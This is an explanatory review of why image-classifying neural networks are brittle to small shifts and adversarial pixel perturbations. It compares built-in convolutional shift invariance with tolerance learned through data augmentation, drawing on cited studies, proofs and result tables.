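# Brittleness of neural networks to small input changes, and what convolutional architectures changed

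## Small input changes, and the networks they affect

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "otter", from a fixed list. The leading ones are neural networks, which are long sequences of arithmetic operations whose constants, called weights, come from training on labelled examples. These networks are brittle in that a change to the picture that no person would notice can change the label.

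Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, shrank photographs until the shorter side was 100 pixels, placed each one on a black 224-by-224-pixel square, and then moved it by one pixel. The two versions look identical to a person. The move changed the top label for close to 30% of the photographs on some of the classifiers tested, which were standard, publicly available networks trained on ImageNet (about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories). Enlarging the photograph from 100 to 101 pixels without moving it also changed labels.

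*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes a better-known case in which nothing in the picture moves. Each pixel value changes by roughly the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, and the network classifies a panda as a gibbon. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the result.

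These are separate problems, though in both a tiny change to the input leads to a wrong answer. Goodfellow and colleagues computed their alteration from the network itself to cause an error, whereas nobody chose the one-pixel shift for that purpose. This difference affects how to measure the errors and probably how to fix them.

### What the networks compute

A network receives an image as an array of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, because each pixel has three values (red, green and blue). Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers often divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. Moving the picture one pixel to the right moves every number into the next column. The picture looks the same, but the number at a given place in the array changes wherever the picture has an edge or some texture.

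A network processes this array in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A dense network is made of *dense* (or "fully connected") layers, in which every unit has its own weight for every input value. A unit that takes the image above as input therefore has 150,528 weights. The weight for one pixel has no built-in relation to the weight for its neighbour, so if a unit has been trained to respond to an ear in one spot, nothing in the structure makes it respond to the same ear one column over.

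A *convolutional* layer applies a much smaller set of weights, called a filter, at every position. A filter covering 3 by 3 pixels of a colour image has only 27 weights. Its responses form a grid called the feature map. When the ear moves, the response to it moves too. The filter is also local. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) describes how a unit's receptive field, the region of the image that feeds it, widens as layers are added but stays centred on the unit's position.

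Convolutional networks usually also contain *pooling* layers, which replace each small window of a feature map, such as 2 by 2 values, with its maximum or average. A layer's *stride* is the distance between the positions it samples in its input. A layer with a stride of 1 samples every position, while one with a stride of 2 samples every second position in each dimension, which leaves a quarter of the values in a two-dimensional map and greatly reduces computation.

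Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, gives a small example of how stride can make a network's output sensitive to shifts in its input. Keeping the maximum of each non-overlapping pair in the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row is first shifted by one place, with the last value wrapping round to the front, the same operation gives 1, 1, 1, 1, and the pattern is lost.

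A *vision transformer* handles position differently. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut the image into square patches, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The network turns each patch into a list of numbers and adds a learned "position embedding", which marks where the patch came from. Attention layers then update each patch's numbers with a weighted mixture of the numbers from all the patches, with weights that depend on the patches' content. In the plain form of this design, the position embeddings start out with no information about the two-dimensional layout, so the network has to learn from its training data which patches are adjacent. A one-pixel sideways shift also moves a column of pixels across each vertical patch boundary, so the content of almost every patch changes a little.

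### Equivariance and invariance

A designer might want a network to have two properties when the image moves. Here *X* is the image, *F* is the network (or part of it), and *Shift* is a movement by some number of pixels.

- *Shift equivariance*: *F*(*Shift*(*X*)) = *Shift*(*F*(*X*)). When the input moves, the output moves by the same amount and is otherwise unchanged.
- *Shift invariance*: *F*(*Shift*(*X*)) = *F*(*X*). When the input moves, the output does not change.

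A classifier needs invariance, because its label for an otter shouldn't change when the otter is in a different part of the image. A system that has to locate the otter needs equivariance, because an invariant output wouldn't show where the otter is. If every layer is equivariant and the last step sums each feature map over all positions, the sum is the same wherever the object is. This is roughly why people long assumed that convolutional networks were shift-invariant, as Chaman and Dokmanić (2020) recall in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*. The argument holds for layers with a stride of 1 but fails with a stride of 2, as Zhang's example with a row of eight numbers shows.

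### Changes that happen, and changes that someone searches for

*Positional brittleness* is a change in output caused by a small change in the position or size of what the image shows. The shift may be random or fixed in advance, as when Azulay and Weiss applied the same one-pixel shift to every photograph. Either way, the choice of shift does not depend on the network.

An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change to the input chosen to make the network err. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) credits Szegedy and colleagues with first observing such perturbations in 2013. The attacker typically knows the network's weights, computes how its error responds to each pixel value, and changes all the values at once, each slightly in the direction that increases the error. The perturbation is computed for one particular network, but it can also make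 other networks err.

The search matters more than the size of the change. In random noise of equal strength, some changes push a unit's sum up and others push it down, so on average they roughly cancel out, whereas the changes in a searched perturbation all push the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried random noise as a defence, training a network on handwritten digits with noise of the same maximum size as the attack. This helped little. The network still misclassified 86.2% of the adversarial digits, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

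Accidental and adversarial changes therefore call for different statistics. When a camera mount vibrates, nobody chooses the offset, so the useful statistic is an average failure rate, or how often a typical offset causes an error. An attacker does choose the perturbation, so one that would turn up only once in a billion random draws still counts as a failure. The useful statistic is then a worst-case measure, the share of images for which no permitted change causes an error.

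A network's average and worst-case accuracy can differ greatly even when images are only shifted and rotated. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tested a standard ImageNet network that classified 76.0% of unaltered images correctly. They shifted images 299 pixels wide by up to 24 pixels in each direction and rotated them by up to 30 degrees. They chose these changes at random to measure average accuracy. To measure worst-case accuracy, they tried every combination on a grid of shifts and rotations, and counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly every time.

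| Permitted change | Accuracy, random draw | Accuracy, worst on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Shift only | 73.2% | 60.4% |
| Rotation only | 67.9% | 45.0% |
| Shift and rotation | 63.4% | 31.4% |

With shifts alone, a random move lowers accuracy by less than three percentage points, but the worst of 25 moves lowers it by more than fifteen. Judged only by the middle column, this network would seem fairly tolerant of shifts. Finding the bad cases also takes little skill, since picking the worst of ten random combinations of shift and rotation lowered accuracy to 47.8%.

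Both shifts of an image and changes to its pixel values can be tested for average or worst-case error. A tester can sample either kind of change at random or search for the most damaging one. But most work on positional brittleness reports averages and most work on pixel perturbations reports worst cases, so a comparison between the two literatures has to allow for that difference.

### How small is small

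Studies of adversarial perturbations cap the size of the change at a value called epsilon, because an attacker with no limit could replace a photograph of a panda with one of a gibbon. They usually measure size in one of two ways.

The *L-infinity* limit caps the largest change to any single value. The usual setting for ImageNet is epsilon = 4/255, which lets a red value of 120 on the 0-to-255 scale become anything from 116 to 124. All 150,528 values can change by this much at once. The *L2* limit caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can change many values slightly or a few values a lot. A common setting for CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images with 3,072 values each, is 0.5. This allows a change of about 2.3 steps on the 0-to-255 scale in every value, or 127 steps, half the full range, in a single value.

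Neither limit is a good description of what people notice. Where a black pixel borders a white one, a one-pixel shift changes a value by 255 steps, about 64 times the ImageNet limit, but the picture looks the same. Engstrom and colleagues make the more general point that closeness in one of these norms is enough for two images to look alike, but not necessary. A network that withstood every perturbation within 4/255 could still fail on a one-pixel shift.

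### The measures

*Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered inputs that a network classifies correctly. *Robust accuracy* is the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the limit.

Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a large network. A grid of shifts and rotations has a few hundred points, but at 4/255 each of the 150,528 values can take up to nine levels, which gives too many combinations to enumerate. Testers therefore attack the network and count the images it still classifies correctly. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard that runs four standard attacks in sequence, each on the images for which the earlier ones failed. The resulting figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a failed search does not prove that no harmful perturbation exists, and better attacks have broken many defences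 that looked strong.

In the leaderboard figures compiled in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the most robust ImageNet model reaches 78.8% clean accuracy and 62.1% robust accuracy at 4/255. For about one image in six, the model labels the original correctly but mislabels it after a pixel change that should make no difference. The newest models on the leaderboard date from 2024, so this result is not very recent.

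*Shift consistency* is the share of test images whose predicted class stays the same after a random shift. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) measures it in the usual way, by shifting each image twice by random amounts between 0 and 32 pixels, cropping the central 224 by 224 pixels each time, and checking whether the two predicted classes match. Each shift brings in new content at one border and drops some at the other, so even a network with perfect internal invariance may score below 100%.

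Consistency scores don't measure correctness, so a network that gave every picture the same label would be perfectly consistent. The scores also depend on which shifts the test includes. *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) also tests shifts by a fraction of a pixel. An earlier design with nearly 100% consistency under whole-pixel shifts did only slightly better than an unmodified network on these fractional shifts.

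### From labels to actions

All of these measures evaluate one output for one picture. Many networks are now part of machines that act on what a camera records, so a wrong output affects the next input.

A *reactive policy* maps the current observation, or a short run of recent ones, to an action without planning ahead. For example, a network might turn each camera frame directly into a motor command for a robot arm.

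In a *closed loop*, each action changes the next observation. Errors can shrink, because the next frame shows the result of a bad move and the policy can correct it, or they can grow, because the bad move leads to views not covered in training.

### Three views of the problem

The *architecture* view is that tolerance to shifts should be built into the structure of the network, where it applies to every input, including those unlike anything in the training set. The *data* view is that a network can learn tolerance from examples, chiefly through data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the images, such as shifted or rescaled crops. The *learned-features* view is that adversarial errors result from what networks learn, because patterns people do not notice can be useful for predicting the label.

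The three views are compatible because they address partly different failures. The architecture and data views mainly concern changes in position and size, while the learned-features view concerns pixel changes found by search. Engstrom and colleagues give direct evidence that a network can be trained to resist one kind of failure and remain vulnerable to the other. On CIFAR-10, a network trained to resist L-infinity perturbations kept 6.0% accuracy under the worst shift and rotation, against 2.8% for a standard network, so the training gave almost no protection against movement. On handwritten digits, the same training lowered that accuracy from 26.0% to 1.2%.

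## The case for building tolerance to shifts into the network

A designer knows before training that an otter shifted one pixel to the left is still an otter. If the network's structure doesn't include this knowledge, the network has to learn it from examples, in the worst case separately for each position.

### A signal that moves by one place

A one-row image of seven pixels with only the fourth pixel bright can be written as (0,0,0,1,0,0,0). A dense unit that has learned to respond to this image might have the weights (0,0,0,1,0,0,0). Multiplying each pixel by its weight and adding the results gives an output of 1. If the bright pixel moves one place to the left, the row becomes (0,0,1,0,0,0,0). The bright pixel is now multiplied by a weight of 0, so the output is 0.

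More training on the first row doesn't help. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in a unit like this in proportion to the input it multiplies. Six of the seven inputs are 0, so training on the first row leaves their weights unchanged. The unit can learn to respond to a bright third pixel only from rows that have one.

A convolutional layer replaces the seven weights with one shared filter, which it applies at every position. In the simplest case, the filter has a single weight of 1. The feature map is then (0,0,0,1,0,0,0) for the first row and (0,0,1,0,0,0,0) for the second, and the sum over the map is 1 for both. A weight learned from a signal in the fourth position therefore works in all seven positions.

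A dense network also has no information about which pixels are neighbours. If someone shuffled the pixels of every training and test image in the same random order, so that each photograph looked like static, a dense network would learn the shuffled images as well as the originals. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) prove this in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* for the common training methods, provided that the starting weights are drawn randomly and independently from the same distribution. Shuffling does affect a convolutional network, because its filters combine neighbouring pixels.

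### Two lines of proof

Write *I*(*x*) for the pixel value at position *x* and *w*(*j*) for the weights of a filter. With a stride of 1, the filter's response at *x* is *r*(*x*) = Σⱼ *w*(*j*) *I*(*x* + *j*). Moving the image by *s* places gives a new image *I*′(*x*) = *I*(*x* − *s*), with responses *r*′. Then:

1. *r*′(*x*) = Σⱼ *w*(*j*) *I*(*x* + *j* − *s*) = *r*(*x* − *s*), so the feature map moves by *s* and is otherwise unchanged.
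2. Σₓ *r*′(*x*) = Σₓ *r*(*x* − *s*) = Σₓ *r*(*x*), because both sums add up the same numbers in a different order.

The first line is shift equivariance and the second is shift invariance. Summing (or averaging) a whole feature map into one number is called *global pooling*. The argument also holds for deeper networks, because applying a nonlinear function to each position separately preserves the shift, and the next convolutional layer produces a shifted map when it receives one.

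Azulay and Weiss, who give the pooling half of this proof, emphasise that it holds for any pattern, even one unlike anything in the training set. They call a system with this property fully invariant. A partially invariant system gives the same answer to a pattern and its shifted copy only if the pattern resembles one from training. This difference is the best argument for the architecture view, since a network that learned its tolerance from pictures of otters might lose it on an animal that wasn't in its training set.

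The proof assumes either that the image wraps round, so that whatever leaves on the right comes back on the left, or that the object stays far enough from the border for nothing to be lost. Real networks usually pad the image with zeros instead. *Tracking translation invariance in CNNs* (2021) summarises experiments in which convolutional networks learned filters that use this border to detect absolute position. Units with large receptive fields could do so even far from the edge, and other kinds of padding improved invariance.

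### Counting weights

Sharing a filter also greatly reduces the number of weights. The table compares possible first layers for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, not counting the constant (bias) that each unit or filter usually adds.

| First layer | Output values | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, 64 units | 64 | 9,633,792 |
| Dense, with as many outputs as the convolutional layer | 3,211,264 | about 483 billion |
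| Convolutional, 64 filters of 3 by 3 pixels | 3,211,264 | 1,728 |

The middle row is the fairer comparison because the convolutional layer computes 64 features at each of 50,176 positions, though an equivalent dense layer would be impractical.

Because a convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position, it cannot, away from the border, respond to an ear on the left of the image and ignore the same ear on the right. This restriction is harmless for photographs of otters, but it could discard useful information where position matters, as in passport photographs, which all have the eyes in about the same place.

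### The neocognitron

The idea of a shared filter is older than its use with modern training methods. In *Neocognitron*, Fukushima (1980) set out to fix a fault in his earlier network, the cognitron, which treated the same pattern in two places as two different patterns.

The neocognitron alternates two kinds of layers. In the first kind, "S-cells" detect features. They form grids in which every cell has the same input weights but takes its input from a different part of the image. Training keeps the weights equal by strengthening the inputs of the cell that responds most strongly in a grid and making the same change for every other cell in that grid. In the second kind of layer, each "C-cell" takes input from a small group of S-cells in one grid and responds strongly if at least one of them does. A feature can therefore move a little without changing the C-cell's output. After three pairs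 of layers, a single C-cell covers the whole image.

Fukushima claimed that the response of the last layer "is not affected by the pattern's position at all". His evidence was a computer simulation with 16-by-16-pixel images. He showed the network the digits 0 to 4 without labels, 20 times each, at a random position each time. After this training, each digit activated its own cell in the last layer wherever it appeared, and the network also recognised some distorted and noisy versions. In a second run, the network told apart the letters X, Y, T and Z. With all ten digits, it worked only if he carefully chose its settings and how he presented the digits, and small deviations had a critical effect. Fukushima suspected that the network had too few grids, but his computer lacked the memory to try more.

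This is weak evidence for "at all". The paper gives examples of recognised patterns but no error rate. The training digits also appeared at random positions, so the simulation cannot separate the effect of structure from that of data, although Fukushima remarks that fixed positions would have made learning easier. More importantly, the two-line proof doesn't apply to the neocognitron. Its grids get coarser with depth, from 16 by 16 cells to 10 by 10 and eventually to a single cell, so the later layers skip positions. Its tolerance must have come largely from the C-cells, which blur position without giving an exact guarantee.

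### The 1989 digit network

Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, kept the shared filters but switched to training with back-propagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to the error on a labelled example so that all the layers can be adjusted together. Their data were digits from handwritten zip codes on mail passing through Buffalo, New York, plus some printed digits.

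"Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network" argues that a dense network powerful enough for the task would have far too many parameters to work well on new digits. A feature detector that is useful in one part of an image is likely to be useful elsewhere, partly because distorted handwriting displaces the strokes. In the paper's network, 576 units share one set of 26 weights (a 5-by-5 filter and a bias). The network has 98,442 connections but only 2,578 independent parameters.

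Most of those parameters are still tied to positions, however. The network is convolutional up to its last layer, which is dense and has separate weights for each position. Each of that layer's ten units takes in 192 values (twelve maps of 4 by 4) and adds a bias, for a total of 1,930 parameters, or three quarters of those in the network.

The network misclassified 3.4% of 2,707 test digits. All the errors were on the 2,007 handwritten ones, so the error rate for handwriting was about 4.6%. When Le Cun and colleagues rejected the 9% of handwritten digits the network was least certain about, the error rate on the rest fell to 1%. They chose the rejection thresholds using the test set, so the 1% figure is probably too low.

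These were very good results for 1989, but they don't measure tolerance to shifts. Preprocessing had already scaled each digit to fit a 16-by-16 box, which removed much of the variation in position, and the experiment included neither deliberately shifted digits nor a dense network for comparison. Le Cun had come closer to such a test in earlier work on 120 digits drawn with a mouse. He placed each drawing at four horizontal positions and split the resulting 480 images at random into training and test sets, so most test images were shifted copies of training images. The five networks he compared ranged from a single dense layer to a design with two convolutional hidden layers. All five fitted the training images perfectly, but their accuracy on the test images differed. Le Cun and colleagues cite this work as showing that architecture strongly influences how well a network generalises.

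### Dense and convolutional layers on shifted images

In *Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kauderer-Abrams (2018) measured shift tolerance directly. He centred handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection, in a frame of 40 by 40 pixels and moved them by up to 10 pixels horizontally and vertically. For each shift, he measured how far the network's output vector moved and divided that by the median distance between outputs for different classes. A score of 0 means the shift left the output unchanged, and a score of 1 means the output changed as much as it typically would for a different digit.

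Kauderer-Abrams trained five small convolutional networks, with one or two convolutional layers and up to two pooling layers. He trained each once on 50,000 centred digits and once on 50,000 randomly shifted ones (four versions of each of 12,500 digits). All reached between 98% and 99% test accuracy. Every network trained on shifted digits was much less sensitive to shifts than every network trained on centred ones, even when the first had one convolutional layer and no pooling and the second had two of each. Among the networks trained on centred digits, the number of layers had no consistent relation to tolerance. Kauderer-Abrams concludes that architecture alone does not make convolutional networks translation-invariant.

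That conclusion is right for the networks he tested, but all of them contain a dense layer of 100 units after the convolutional part. In the version without pooling, each of those units has a separate weight for each of the 1,600 positions in every feature map. When a digit moves across the frame, its features move across the maps and reach weights that training on centred digits barely changed. The same problem arose in the seven-pixel example, but here it occurs after the convolutional layers. The experiment shows that equivariant layers are not enough for tolerance to shifts when a dense layer follows them. It doesn't test the second line of the proof, since none of the networks used global pooling, and it doesn't compare convolutional networks with purely dense ones.

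Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, provide the missing comparison between a dense layer and global pooling. They took the convolutional layers of VGG-16, an older network still in wide use, and trained different final stages on 60,000 photographs from 160 ImageNet classes. They tested each version on 10,000 photographs, shifted by up to 50 pixels in each direction. They tiled each photograph into a mosaic before shifting it, so that content leaving one side came back on the other, as the proof assumes.

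| Final stage | Trainable parameters | Mean accuracy over all shifts | Mean loss compared with no shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, with position-specific weights | 5,243,040 | 64.0% | 9 points |
| Global average of the last feature maps | 82,080 | 66.4% | 6 points |
| Global averages from several depths | 235,680 | 63.6% | 5 points |
| Position-specific weights plus global averages | 5,478,560 | 67% | 9 points |

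The dense version has 64 times as many parameters as the one below it, which is consistent with having a separate set of weights for each position of an 8-by-8 map. In the last row, adding global averages while keeping the position-specific weights did not improve robustness, so the benefit in the middle rows seems to come from removing those weights.

Pooling had a modest effect. It reduced the loss in accuracy by three or four percentage points, but the pooled networks still lost five or six. The paper's abstract makes the tradeoff look slightly better than it was, because it lists the smallest parameter count and the 66.4% accuracy alongside a loss of 0.05 from a different version.

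### How many examples each family needs

A large enough dense network can compute anything that a convolutional network can, with most of its weights set to 0 and the rest copies of each other. The case for convolution therefore depends on which solutions training finds and how many examples it takes to find them, rather than on what the networks can represent.

Li and colleagues begin with a task much like the seven-pixel row. A row of *d* pixels is 0 everywhere except at one random position, where the value is +1 or −1, and the label is that sign. A shared filter followed by a sum gives the label directly. But when a dense network is trained by ordinary gradient descent from random Gaussian starting weights, its prediction for a new row depends on the training rows only through inner products, which are computed by multiplying pixels at the same position and adding the results. If the new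 row's nonzero pixel is at a position that was always 0 in training, its inner product with every training row is 0 whichever sign the pixel has, so the network can't tell +1 from −1. With fewer than *d*/2 training examples, at least half of new rows are of this kind, so the network is wrong at least a quarter of the time.

Their second task is closer to real image recognition. Each row has two white pixels on a black background, either side by side or with one black pixel between them, and the network has to distinguish the two cases. A convolutional network can do this with a filter that adds neighbouring pixels, subtracts 1 and replaces negative results with 0. For (0,1,1,0,0) the feature map is (0,1,0,0), which sums to 1. For (0,1,0,1,0) it is (0,0,0,0), which sums to 0. These sums are the same wherever the pattern is, so one example of each pattern is enough to classify it at every position.

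A dense network has to learn the positions bit by bit. If the white pixels of a new row fall in a region that was black in every training row, some reshuffling of the pixels will separate an adjacent pair and leave all the training rows unchanged. A training method that doesn't depend on pixel order must treat the original row and the reshuffled one alike, although their labels differ. Li and colleagues prove that, for rows of *d* pixels, any such method needs at least *d*/10 examples to bring its expected error down to 25%. A two-layer convolutional network that fits its training examples needs at most log₂(1/δ) + 2 examples to make no errors, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For a row of 10,000 pixels, the first bound is at least 1,000 examples, and the second is at most nine when δ is 1%. The lower bound covers dense networks trained with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent.

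The paper's largest gap between dense and convolutional networks comes from a task that doesn't involve shifts. The input is 2*d* random numbers, and the label records whether the squares of the first half add up to more than the squares of the second half. To get below a certain fixed error rate, a dense network trained by ordinary gradient descent needs a number of examples that grows at least in proportion to *d*², while the number a convolutional network needs does not grow with *d*. Sharing weights helps because the network has to do the same calculation, squaring a number, at every position. Li and colleagues also ran a version of this task on 32-by-32 colour images, both random noise and CIFAR-10 photographs, with labels that compared the strength of two colour channels. Small convolutional networks consistently did better than dense networks with up to 10,000 units per layer.

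These tasks are artificial, and a proof about two white pixels doesn't establish how many photographs a dense network would need to learn to recognise objects. The lower bound also no longer applies if the network is trained on shifted copies of each image, because shifting makes use of the order of the pixels and the theorem covers only methods that are unaffected by shuffling them. In the two-pixel task, shifting one example of each pattern to every position would produce every possible image. The theorem therefore shows how many examples are needed when knowledge about shifts is left out of both the structure and the data, but not that this knowledge has to be built into the structure.

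### Where the guarantee ends

The equation for invariance compares an image only with shifted copies of itself, so it doesn't limit how much other changes can affect the output. Adding 0.1 to each pixel in the seven-pixel row raises the sum from 1 to 1.7, wherever the bright pixel is. The output is then off by 70%, even though the network is still perfectly shift-invariant. The proof therefore doesn't show whether convolution makes networks more or less vulnerable to such pixel changes.

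The guarantee doesn't cover rotations either. When Alabau-Bosque and colleagues rotated their test images by up to 20 degrees, the accuracy of every version fell steadily as the angle grew. They had expected pooling to give no advantage here.

Even for shifts, the proof requires that no layer skips positions, as Zhang's example with a row of eight numbers showed. If one layer has a stride of 2, line 1 holds only for shifts by a multiple of 2 pixels, and each further layer with a stride of 2 doubles that multiple.

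The neocognitron, the 1989 digit network and VGG-16 all skip positions. Le Cun and colleagues did so deliberately, arguing that later layers need to know less precisely where a feature is, and that a coarser map makes a small shift matter less. That argument is reasonable for typical shifts, but skipping positions gives up the exact guarantee. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues attribute much of the sensitivity that remained in their pooled networks to the layers that skip positions.

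## The case for teaching tolerance through training data

A designer who knows that a shifted otter is still an otter can also train the network on shifted images of otters. This approach is more general than sharing filters because it works with any network design and can cover enlarged and rotated images as well as shifted ones.

### How altered copies enter training

Data augmentation randomly alters each image every time the training program draws it, and keeps the label. To shift a small image, the program typically adds a border a few pixels wide and crops a window of the original size at a random position. With a larger photograph, it can crop a random part, which moves the object within the frame, and rescale that part to the network's input size, which changes the object's size. People who train robots from camera images also use random shifts.

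Training adjusts the weights to lower the *loss*, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Without augmentation, the program minimises the average of *L*(*F*(*X*), *y*) over the training images *X* and their labels *y*. With augmentation, it minimises the average of *L*(*F*(*T*(*X*)), *y*), where *T* is a random alteration, which trains the network to label the altered copies correctly. But the loss doesn't include a comparison of *F*(*T*(*X*)) with *F*(*X*), so a network can reach a low loss by separately learning what an otter looks like at each position.

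The dense unit from the seven-pixel example can learn tolerance this way, but only to shifts that appear in training. If training moves the bright pixel to all seven positions, it updates every weight, and the unit can learn the weights (1,1,1,1,1,1,1), which give the same output as a shared filter followed by a sum. If training moves the pixel by at most one place, the pixel lands only on positions 3, 4 and 5, and the other four weights never change.

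Ordinary photographs already contain some of this variation, because otters appear in different parts of the frame. *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021) finds that ImageNet networks mostly learn their invariances from the photographs themselves, regardless of augmentation. The exception was tolerance to shifts, which standard augmentation did increase.

### Small crops and larger shifts

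Real networks can generalise further than the seven-pixel unit. In *Generalization to translation shifts*, Gunasekar (2022) centred CIFAR-10 images in a plain frame with an 8-pixel margin on each side, trained several networks on these images, and tested the networks with the image at every position in the frame. The augmented training runs moved images by at most 4 pixels in either direction, while the tests moved them by up to 8.

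She compared ResNet-18 (a common convolutional network), CaiT (a variant of the vision transformer) and ResMLP (built mainly from dense layers). The table gives their accuracy on centred test images. The "full recipe" adds several other alterations to the crops, such as erasing part of an image or blending two images.

| Augmentation | ResNet-18 | CaiT | ResMLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 77.6% | 80.0% |
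| Mirror images and crops of up to 4 pixels | 96.1% | 87.7% | 87.7% |
| Full recipe without shifts | 96.4% | 95.1% | 91.9% |
| Full recipe | 97.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% |

Without augmentation, ResNet-18's accuracy fell by about 10%, to 81.8%, at the worst position, while CaiT and ResMLP lost as much as 30 to 50%. Training on mirror images and small crops was enough to keep the accuracy of a ResNet-18 with a different normalisation step between 95.6% and 96.0% everywhere in the frame. With the full augmentation recipe, CaiT's accuracy also held steady across the frame, and ResMLP's fell only at the larger shifts.

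These results support the data view, because a network with no built-in treatment of shifts matched a convolutional one. They also show that convolution helps, because ResNet-18 needed only the simplest augmentation to reach the same level.

### From one set of images to another

Gunasekar's networks saw the same ten classes in training and testing. A network would be more useful if it could learn to tolerate shifts from one set of images and apply that tolerance to another. Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, tested whether convolutional networks can do this.

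One experiment resized each picture to 50 by 50 pixels and placed it on a black canvas of 224 by 224. Each network first learned to classify pictures that always sat at the left edge, halfway up. It was then tested on the same pictures all over the canvas, so any errors came from the new positions rather than from unfamiliar pictures. Networks that started from random weights mostly failed. VGG-16 and AlexNet did no better than chance, and only one of the seven networks, DenseNet-121, did well on most of the five picture sets. Adding global average pooling to VGG-16 raised its accuracy to 98%, but ResNet-50 did poorly even though it already includes this layer.

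Every network did better at new positions, on every picture set, when it started from weights already trained on ImageNet, where random crops had moved the objects around. In a further test with 26 handwritten letters, VGG-16 scored 5% when it started from random weights (chance is 3.8%) and 84% when it started from ImageNet weights.

ImageNet teaches a network much more than tolerance to shifts, so Biscione and Bowers replaced it with simple pictures scattered over the whole canvas. After training on scattered letters, VGG-16 learned digits only at the left edge, then recognised 96.8% of them across the canvas. The researchers compared activations near the networks' output, using a score that is 1 if a picture and its shifted copy produce identical activations and 0 if their activations differ as much as those of two unrelated pictures. Before training, almost all scores were below 0.2.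 After training on one scattered set, the networks averaged 0.83 on other picture sets they had never seen.

This learning depended on two conditions, the first being that each class has to appear everywhere. Biscione and Bowers split the canvas into nine areas and trained VGG-16 with two letters in each. The training pictures covered the whole canvas, but the network recognised each letter only in its own area. In another run, 25 letters appeared everywhere and Z only in the upper right quarter, and the network never recognised a Z anywhere else. In both cases a picture's position helps to predict its label, so the network can lower its loss by using position. When the upper right quarter stayed empty for all letters, using position no longer helped in this way, and the network did recognise some letters there.

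The other condition is that later training must not undo the tolerance. Networks first learned to recognise 3D objects all over the canvas, with at least 95% accuracy in almost all cases. After further training on the same objects at the left edge only, their average accuracy over the canvas fell to 79.6%. Biscione and Bowers attribute the drop to *catastrophic interference*, in which new training overwrites what earlier training stored in the weights. Adapting a general-purpose network to a narrower set of pictures, such as parts that always sit in the middle of a conveyor belt, could cause the same problem.

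### Patterns unlike the training images

In *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* (2023), Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues tested whether learned invariance holds beyond the training data, as built-in invariance does. They compared two small dense networks that classified digits at three horizontal positions. They trained both with augmentation, but gave one shared weights and pooling in its first layer, which made it exactly invariant to these shifts.

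The two networks were almost equally accurate, at 96.2% with augmentation alone and 96.6% with built-in invariance. But the network trained with augmentation alone, which had no shared weights, gave noticeably different raw scores to a digit and its shifted copy, though usually the same label. It also relied on partly different features of the digit at each position. As Moskalev and colleagues point out, training doesn't require a network to learn anything more once its labels are right. When they gradually blended pictures of clothing into the digits, the learned invariance deteriorated quickly, while the built-in invariance held.

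One remedy is to add the missing comparison between *F*(*T*(*X*)) and *F*(*X*) to the loss as a penalty. This made the network nearly invariant, even on the blended images, but lowered its accuracy to 93.1%. The penalty made the network less sensitive to all changes in its input, including those that distinguish one digit from another.

Other experiments found smaller losses of invariance on unfamiliar data. *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (2025) reports that the invariance two-layer networks learned from handwritten digits hardly weakened on a completely different dataset. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022) reports that, on unfamiliar images, convolutional networks trained with augmentation were only a little less invariant to rotation than those with rotation built in, and both were far more invariant than networks with random weights. But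 in *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020), invariance varied much more between training runs on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. Learned tolerance therefore often carries over in part, but a test on familiar images doesn't show how far.

### Training on the worst of ten

Augmentation lowers an average loss, so it may not improve the worst cases. Engstrom and colleagues measured this with their grid of 775 combinations per image, made from five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 rotation angles. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet in several ways.

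| Training | Unaltered images | Random shift and rotation | Worst shift | Worst shift and rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No random crops | 70.8% | 59.1% | 45.2% | 16.5% |
| Standard, with random crops | 76.0% | 63.4% | 60.4% | 31.4% |
| Random shifts and rotations | 66.0% | 68.6% | 45.7% | 32.9% |
| Worst of ten random shifts and rotations | 76.1% | 73.2% | 61.2% | 52.8% |

The third row shows what one would expect from training on an average loss. Training on random shifts and rotations raised accuracy on randomly altered photographs by five percentage points, so that the network did better on them than on unaltered ones, but worst-case accuracy rose by only 1.5 points. The same augmentation helped much more on smaller images, raising worst-case accuracy from 26% to 96% on handwritten digits and from 3% to 59% on CIFAR-10.

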